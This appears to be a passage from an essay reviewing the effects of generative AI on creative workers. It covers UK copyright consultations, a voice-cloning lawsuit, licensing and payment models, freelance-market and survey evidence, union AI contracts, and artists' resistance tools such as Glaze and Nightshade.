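In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owner objected. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that only 3% of respondents to the consultation backed the plan. Berry and Huang, writing for the law firm Linklaters, report that the creative industries feared developers would use their work without payment to compete directly with them. When the government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026, ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

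In Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had more than 10,000 signatures, creators asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on. The government replied in August that it would look at "best practice" on disclosure, which is much less than a legal duty. In an October letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked which minister was responsible for the policy and when the consultation on digital replicas that ministers had planned for the summer would begin.

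That consultation matters to performers because it may lead to a new personality right, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm. The right could cover a person's voice even where copyright does not.

### What a cloned voice actor can claim

The New York case *Lehrman v. Lovo* shows why such a right might be useful. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, made recordings for clients they found through the freelance site Fiverr. They say the clients promised to use the recordings only for research or test scripts. Lehrman later heard what sounded like his own voice on a podcast about the dangers of AI. The clients had been working for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices.

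In July 2025 the judge dismissed the actors' trade mark claims and most of their copyright claims. American copyright law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording, so a clone that speaks new sentences doesn't infringe the original recording. But the actors could still sue Lovo for breaking its promises, for misleading consumers, and under a New York law that forbids the commercial use of a living person's voice without written consent. Sage could also sue over Lovo's use of one of her actual recordings.

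Laura would struggle with each of these claims. Lovo allegedly broke limits on how it could use the recordings, whereas Laura had signed her recordings away. A company could present her signature as written consent, and a court might not accept her argument that she never agreed to a clone. The New York law would probably not help her anyway, because she is Irish.

In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) note that many countries protect a person's name and image, and that Denmark has changed its copyright law to deal with deepfakes. A standard contract might still require actors to give up such protection.

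### Licensing and consent

If courts or lawmakers decide that training needs permission, developers will have to buy licences. Glenster, Hampton and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries*, recommend this for Britain, along with compulsory disclosure of training data and better protection for performers. They point out that the creative industries contribute £124.6 billion to the economy and AI companies only £3.7 billion. The comparison slightly favours the creative industries, because their official definition includes software. Their better argument is that legal uncertainty hurts both sides, since it also discourages businesses from adopting AI.

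Licensing pays whoever holds the rights. Malevé (2024), in *Lost in Compression*, notes that Getty has released its own image generator, trained on its own collection. In his view, Stability AI appropriates pictures directly, while Getty does so through contracts that its dominant position lets it impose on photographers. A victory for Getty in London would therefore not necessarily help the photographers. Doctorow sees the same problem in any new right that artists can sell, and it is one reason Parker and Goldenfein would prefer AI platforms to be run as public utilities.

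Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI research arm, think permission should also be more specific. Under an opt-out, artists have to find every copy of their work online and object to every developer. The usual method is a file listing the pages that web crawlers should avoid, but some crawlers ignore it. An objection comes too late once a developer has trained the model. Hutiri and colleagues want developers to assume that artists have not given permission, and to check again whenever a user makes a request. A singer could then allow people to use her voice in a classroom exercise but not in an advertisement.

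This would deal with style and voices, which a licence for training data mostly doesn't. But the developer would have to recognise whose style a user wants, which can be hard when a request, such as "a misty fantasy castle", doesn't name an artist.

### How payment can increase displacement

Payment might still not protect creators' work. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) mathematically model a platform like Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures and also offers an image generator trained on them.

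The model has two creators, one better than the other. Customers differ in taste and lose some value when a creator's style doesn't quite match theirs. The AI can match any taste exactly, but only if the platform trains it on both creators' work. In the simplest case, the AI's quality is the average of the two creators'. Creators keep a share of their own sales and bear a cost for staying on the platform. If one leaves, she takes her training data with her.

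Luo and colleagues compare two rules. Under the first, creators must allow training for free. Under the second, they can refuse, and those who agree share part of the AI revenue.

In one of their examples, the better creator's work has a quality of 0.7 and the other's 0.4, and creators receive 30% of revenue. With 1,000 customers, and one unit of quality or price worth £100, their formulas give these results:

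| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the better creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Price of a creator's picture | £27.50 | £35.10 | £62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | £55 | £55 |
| Weaker creator's income | £1,031 | £516 | £7,631 |
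| Better creator's income | £3,506 | £3,675 | £9,038 |
| Platform's income | £10,588 | £42,892 | £38,894 |

Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator £516. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it has to keep creators' pictures cheap enough for her to sell enough to cover that cost, or it loses her training data. Once it pays for data, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' pictures to £62.50, which is more than anyone would pay for hers, and most customers move to the AI even though it is no better or cheaper than before.

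The share of customers who buy from a person falls from about 40% to 7.5%, yet both creators earn much more. Customers are worse off, because those who still buy from a person pay more and the rest pay as much as the AI is worth to them. The platform also earns less, so in this example it would pay creators for their data only if the law required it. If the AI became good enough, the better creator would also lose all her customers, and both creators would earn only data payments.

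Whether this result is bad depends on what one wants for artists. Someone who only needs the money to support other work, as many actors do, might welcome it. An illustrator who wants people to buy her pictures would earn more but have no audience for them.

The result does not hold under some conditions. If users have to work hard to get what they want from the AI, they go back to creators. If the platform pays people according to how much their data improves the AI, someone whose data adds little may earn too little to stay. The incomes in the table also depend on two people sharing 30% of all AI revenue. A company that trained on millions of books would divide the money among so many authors that few could live on it.

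Luo and colleagues also assume that creators can take their data back, and they acknowledge that a platform with perpetual rights would have less reason to protect sales. A developer that has already scraped a painter's pictures has no such reason, nor does the company that owns Laura's recordings. The free-training rule therefore doesn't protect the painter or Laura, so paying them wouldn't weaken any protection. Both would be better off with the money, but Laura has already signed away the right to ask for it.

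## Lost creative work and artists' collective resistance

Paying artists for training data does little for actors whose clients have stopped hiring them. *Feeding the Machine* argues that this happens because a clone like Laura's is cheap and good enough for the routine jobs that pay an actor's bills, even if it doesn't match the actor.

This fits poorly with the book's focus on jobs that exist now, and with Muldoon's view that most workers have more to fear from AI managing them than from AI replacing them. For creative work, the book does argue that AI replaces people, so it needs evidence that clients are buying less from them.

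### Freelance and image markets

Freelance platforms tend to show such changes early, because clients post each job separately and can stop as soon as they find a cheaper option. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, compared posts for work that AI could easily take over with posts for more manual work, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to the manual jobs. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, the data covered 1.4 million posts up to July 2023, and writing posts fell most, by about 30%. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and better paid, but more freelancers competed for them.

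Those figures are now more than three years old. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report newer data, up to June 2026, in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. They work for OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, which both have an interest in the findings. Content writing fell from about 1.8% of Upwork's posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.3% a year later, and art and illustration fell from 1.2% to 1.1%. Video and animation grew to almost 10%. A category can lose share even if its posts increase, but between 2023 and 2025 the number of content-writing posts did fall, more than twice as fast as Upwork's posts overall.

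Chin and colleagues also compared these changes with what people use ChatGPT for. In 43 of 63 categories, the change was what one would expect if people were using AI instead of hiring someone. Among these 43, the categories that were relatively common in ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, and the others gained share. The remaining 20 categories showed the opposite pattern. The researchers couldn't match ChatGPT users to Upwork clients, so they don't claim that one change caused the other.

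It is less clear that only routine work is at risk. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers lost contracts and earnings along with everyone else, and may have lost more. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the field, is more cautious because the losses among the best freelancers are not always statistically significant. If the losses are real, the book's claim is too mild, because being good at the job would not be enough to protect an actor.

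In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art where most artists had not taken up AI as a main tool. After a popular image generator launched, illustrators in this majority posted less and their pictures attracted fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same characters and style from one panel to the next. Uploads and bookmarks aren't income, though they help artists find customers. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) used data from a large stock-image marketplace that began to accept labelled AI pictures in December 2022. The market grew, but AI pictures also displaced other pictures. Buyers can therefore gain from AI, as can sellers who use it, while photographers who don't use it lose sales.

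Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found little sign that American artists in the occupations most exposed to language models had earned less by the end of 2023, although employment grew more slowly in some of those occupations. This is compatible with the platform studies. Many artists have salaries or several sources of income, so a fall in small commissions may take years to show in their annual earnings, and 2023 was early in the adoption of generative AI.

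### What creators report

Surveys can reach people whose work never passes through a platform, but they rely on respondents to know why their income fell. They also mix losses with fears. The three surveys below differ widely on losses but much less on fears.

Katell, Aitken and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Industries and GenAI*, surveyed British creative workers in 2024. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* (2025) covers novelists, 90% of whom have traditional publishers. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports on a much larger online survey by the Freelance League of Japan.

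| Survey | Responses | Say AI has already reduced their income | Fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katell and colleagues | 283 | 55% | – |
| University of Cambridge | 258 | 39% | 85% expect to earn less because of AI, and 51% think it likely to replace their work entirely |
| The Decoder | 24,991 | 12%, by at least a tenth | 89% see a threat to their livelihood |

The 55% is probably too high for British creative workers as a whole, because unions distributed the first round of the survey, three-quarters of respondents were union members, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer. The Japanese figure leaves out anyone who lost less than a tenth of their income. The 51% measures only how worried novelists were in early 2025.

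In the British survey, 61% of freelancers said AI had reduced their pay, compared with 30% of employees. Employees were also more likely to say that AI had made them more productive. An employee who finishes early still gets her full salary, but a freelancer's client may ask for a lower price. The Japanese respondents who had lost income said clients wanted faster work for lower fees and often insisted on AI tools.

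The novelists come closest to Laura's situation. Most authors can't live on their novels, and the median author in Britain earned £7,000 in 2022. They supplement this with jobs such as copywriting and translation, but Clementine Collett, who ran the University of Cambridge survey, says that work is rapidly disappearing. Some of the 39% have therefore lost income without losing readers to AI. "Feeding the Machine" describes the same mechanism, though it doesn't profile novelists.

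### Testing the "good enough" claim

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how well AI writes literary prose, where one might expect human writers to be safest. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. AI models received the same instructions and sample passages. The writers and 516 other college-educated readers then compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

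At first the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, by odds of about six to one on style and eight to one on quality. The general readers already thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on a narrow set of examples. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author. After this, the trained readers chose the AI passage 74% of the time on style and 58% on quality, and the general readers chose it 80% and 70% of the time. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, not including the work of turning raw output into a book. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel of that length.

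The second stage used only 30 AI passages, one per author. It also compared the machine with people imitating someone else's style, which is not what writers usually do best, and a good page is much easier to produce than a good novel. Readers might also have chosen differently if they had known which passages were machine-written. Still, the result is worse for writers than the book's premise requires, because a client who wants a product description will accept adequate text, while here many readers preferred the cheaper, machine-written version of something difficult. GPT-4o is also well behind current models.

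In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the novels to daily Amazon sales. Novels with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles but 12% of early sales, so they sold worse on average than the rest. But their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026.

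To compare books from different years fairly, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted each book's pre-orders and first 90 days of sales. Among novels with no detected AI text, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. Other things could have changed between those years, but a general decline would not easily explain why the genres with the least AI did best.

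The catalogue's 38-fold growth deserves less weight because the sample includes only books published since January 2023, so it was bound to grow quickly from a small start. The study may also have missed some AI text, since a leading detector failed to recognise 97% of the fine-tuned passages in the 2025 experiment. If some novels classed as human-written contain AI text of that quality, the study may understate how much of the market AI has taken.

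### What unions have won

Screenwriters and actors were already organising on a large scale, as the book recommends, while the authors were finishing it.

The Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, was on strike for almost five months in 2023. It wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, and from training AI on its members' work. Under the resulting contract, a studio can't require writers to use AI and must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated. It also can't treat AI text as source material. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for a new screenplay, so without this rule a producer could generate a poor draft and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate.

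One translator told Katell and colleagues that clients kept asking for "edits" of machine translations at far below a translator's normal rate, even though the texts were so bad that they needed more work than usual. Another earned a third of what they had made ten years earlier. Screenwriters saw the same problem coming and had a union strong enough to prevent it. They didn't get a ban on training AI on their work, and only kept the right to argue that it is unlawful.

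Actors in the union SAG-AFTRA struck for almost four months that year, partly because they feared that studios would scan background performers once and reuse the scans forever. They won a requirement that studios get performers' consent and pay them when making digital replicas of them. The studio must also describe how it intends to use the replica, which nobody did for Laura. But a studio can still create an artificial character that resembles no particular actor if it notifies the union and gives it a chance to bargain. An actor who refuses consent may also lose the part to one who agrees.

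Video game performers in the same union went on strike in July 2024 and ratified a new contract a year later. They wanted protection for everyone whose voice or movements go into a game, including motion-capture performers who never appear on screen. They won consent and disclosure rules for replicas, higher pay, and a right to suspend consent to new AI material during a strike. Unlike Laura, they can stop their clones from doing new work while they are on strike. But the contract covers only companies that have signed it, and a studio can hire non-union voices or record abroad.

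In Britain, the performers' union Equity has campaigned over existing contracts. Katell and colleagues cite an Equity survey in which 61% of respondents had signed contracts giving AI firms ownership and unlimited use of their biometric data, such as their face or voice. In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure better AI terms from producers. Almost all who voted said yes. This was an indicative ballot, which puts pressure on employers but doesn't authorise industrial action. Members who refused a scan based only on this ballot could have lost the job.

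All these unions bargain with companies that need many performers or writers at once. An illustrator with forty small clients has no comparable company to strike against, and in the United States, self-employed people who agree on prices risk breaking competition law. Freelancers who try to negotiate alone do badly. A voice actor told Katell and colleagues about asking a client to promise in writing not to clone or sell the recordings. The client said it wouldn't do either, but refused to sign and eventually stopped replying. Another participant disliked contracts that allow AI use, but said "I can't afford that loss of income all the time".

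### Refusing alone

Artists without a union can resist generative AI in other ways. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, interviewed 15 queer artists in the spring of 2024. One had stopped putting art online and showed it only in person. Others avoided AI tools out of solidarity with the artists whose work the tools were trained on. One participant described writers who put requests not to scrape their work at the top of their stories, but doubted that this would stop anybody. Only one of the 15 lived mainly from art, which probably made it easier for the others to give up an online audience.

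For some professionals, refusing to use AI has become a selling point. An illustrator quoted in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) has clients who come partly because the work involves no AI, and many conventions ban AI pictures from artists' sales tables. But customers then want proof, and Taylor and colleagues heard of fan artists who film themselves drawing because strangers accuse them of using AI.

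Withholding work has measurable effects when many people do it. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes research on Unsplash, a photography site. After their pictures went into an AI dataset, photographers uploaded about 40% fewer new ones than similar users and were more likely to leave altogether. The researchers didn't ask them why. According to *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, artists became less active on one Chinese platform after it launched an image generator, and more active on another after it banned AI art. Platforms that need new pictures have much more reason to notice such changes than developers that already hold billions of old ones.

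Artists can also alter their pictures with Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago that make changes people barely notice. Glaze disguises the style, so that a model trained on a charcoal portrait may learn something closer to an abstract painting. Nightshade misleads the model about the subject, so that enough altered pictures of dogs could teach it to draw cats when asked for dogs. Neither program protects copies that a developer collected earlier, and in 2025 researchers showed that a program called LightShed could detect Nightshade's changes and remove much of their effect. Artists can't update pictures that someone has already downloaded, so one successful attack can undo the protection on years of work.

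Artists also find it hard to keep refusing AI when their competitors use it. In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, 13 of whom stayed to the end. Most of the group moved from resistance to what the researchers call reluctant adoption, often because other painters were using AI. Their worries about copyright grew over the same period.

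### Artists who work for the machine

Some creative workers now earn money by improving the systems that compete with them. Companies such as Scale AI and Mercor, which supply AI developers with human-made training material, have recruited writers and other creative professionals. A writer might write an ideal answer to a request, or compare two of a model's stories and say which is better. The developer then adjusts the model towards the answers the writer preferred.

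Writers who rate stories for AI contractors are the best support for the book's claim that artists and data workers belong to one labour system. Unlike a novelist whose book was scraped, such a writer has taken a job in the AI industry and is an annotator in every sense the book uses. She doesn't know who will profit from her judgement, and the contractor can end the work when it is no longer needed for the model. She is still likely to earn far more than the book's annotator in Uganda, because developers pay extra for fluent English and professional skill.

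Translators can reach a similar position without changing profession. One told Katell and colleagues that clients no longer commissioned translations, only reviews of AI-generated text. Of the translators they surveyed, 86% said AI had made their work less secure, the highest rate in any field. Correcting machine text may not be secure work either. Chin and colleagues found that AI-generated writing shrank as a share of AI-related work on Upwork between 2023 and 2025, while video production and marketing grew.

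Freelance platforms, which Graham studied long before this book, also connect the two groups. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), about Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI, draws on his earlier research into online work, where people in poorer countries compete for clients in richer ones and workers far outnumber jobs. Illustrators on Upwork are in that market whether they live in Dhaka or Dublin, while novelists with publishers and royalties are mostly outside it unless they need the copywriting work that used to pay their rent.
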